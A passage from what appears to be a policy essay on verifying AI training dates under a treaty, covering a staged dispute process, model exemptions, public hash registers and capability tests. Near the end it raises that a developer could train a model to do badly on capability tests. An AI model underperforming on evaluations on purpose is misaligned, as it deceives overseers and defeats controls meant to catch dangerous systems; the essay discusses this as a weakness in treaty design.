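| One week | Repeat the check on another machine with a fresh copy of the file | The hashes match |
| One month | Ask for receipts, outside copies and suppliers' records | An outside record shows that the model is old |
| Three months | Re-run parts of the training and interview staff separately | The inspectors find the cause of the mismatch |
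| Four months | Put the evidence to a panel from several countries | The panel decides |

Most developers could stop at the first or second stage without revealing secrets. The panel needs three verdicts: honest error, deliberate lie, or not proven. If the verdict is "not proven" and the treaty presumes that unlisted models are new, the developer should lose the model but face no other penalty. If the dispute is about a listed model such as Plover, Larkfield can keep the exemption by going back to the registered file.

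### Doing without the date

If a treaty exempted no models, no one would gain from giving a false training date. Several governments eventually came close to allowing no exemptions for ivory. Scher and colleagues reject this approach for AI because they want people to keep the benefits of current systems.

A compromise would be to let all exemptions expire on a fixed day. If that day were 31 December 2030, a false date that Larkfield presented in September 2028 would give it at most 28 months of use. Customers would have that long to move to lawful models, though these might be worse. The case for an expiry date is stronger if old models will become more dangerous as people build better tools around them.

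Exempting only models on a published list amounts to the strict rule with a public register, so honest developers who registered late would still lose their models. Any customer or cloud company could hash a model file and check whether it was legal. The Washington Naval Treaty worked in much this way for battleships, but none of the AI proposals discussed so far includes a closed public list of old models. Competitors and rival states could learn from the list which unreleased models a developer had, although a list of bare hashes would reveal much less.

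The remaining option is to judge a model by what it can do, regardless of its age. Cankaya suggests that approval could depend on passing a standard set of tests. Pachocki makes a related proposal for limits based partly on how well a model predicts text. Inspectors can test a finished model, so the drafters' objection to limiting abilities, that nobody can predict them before training, does not apply.

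Testing has its own problems. Larkfield could train Heron to do badly on the tests, and better tools could make a model more capable after it had passed. A limit on abilities would also let Larkfield keep a model it had trained illegally if the model scored below the limit. To take that model away, inspectors would again have to show when Larkfield trained it. Capability tests are more useful as a second condition, so that an old model loses its exemption if it proves too dangerous, even if its date is genuine.
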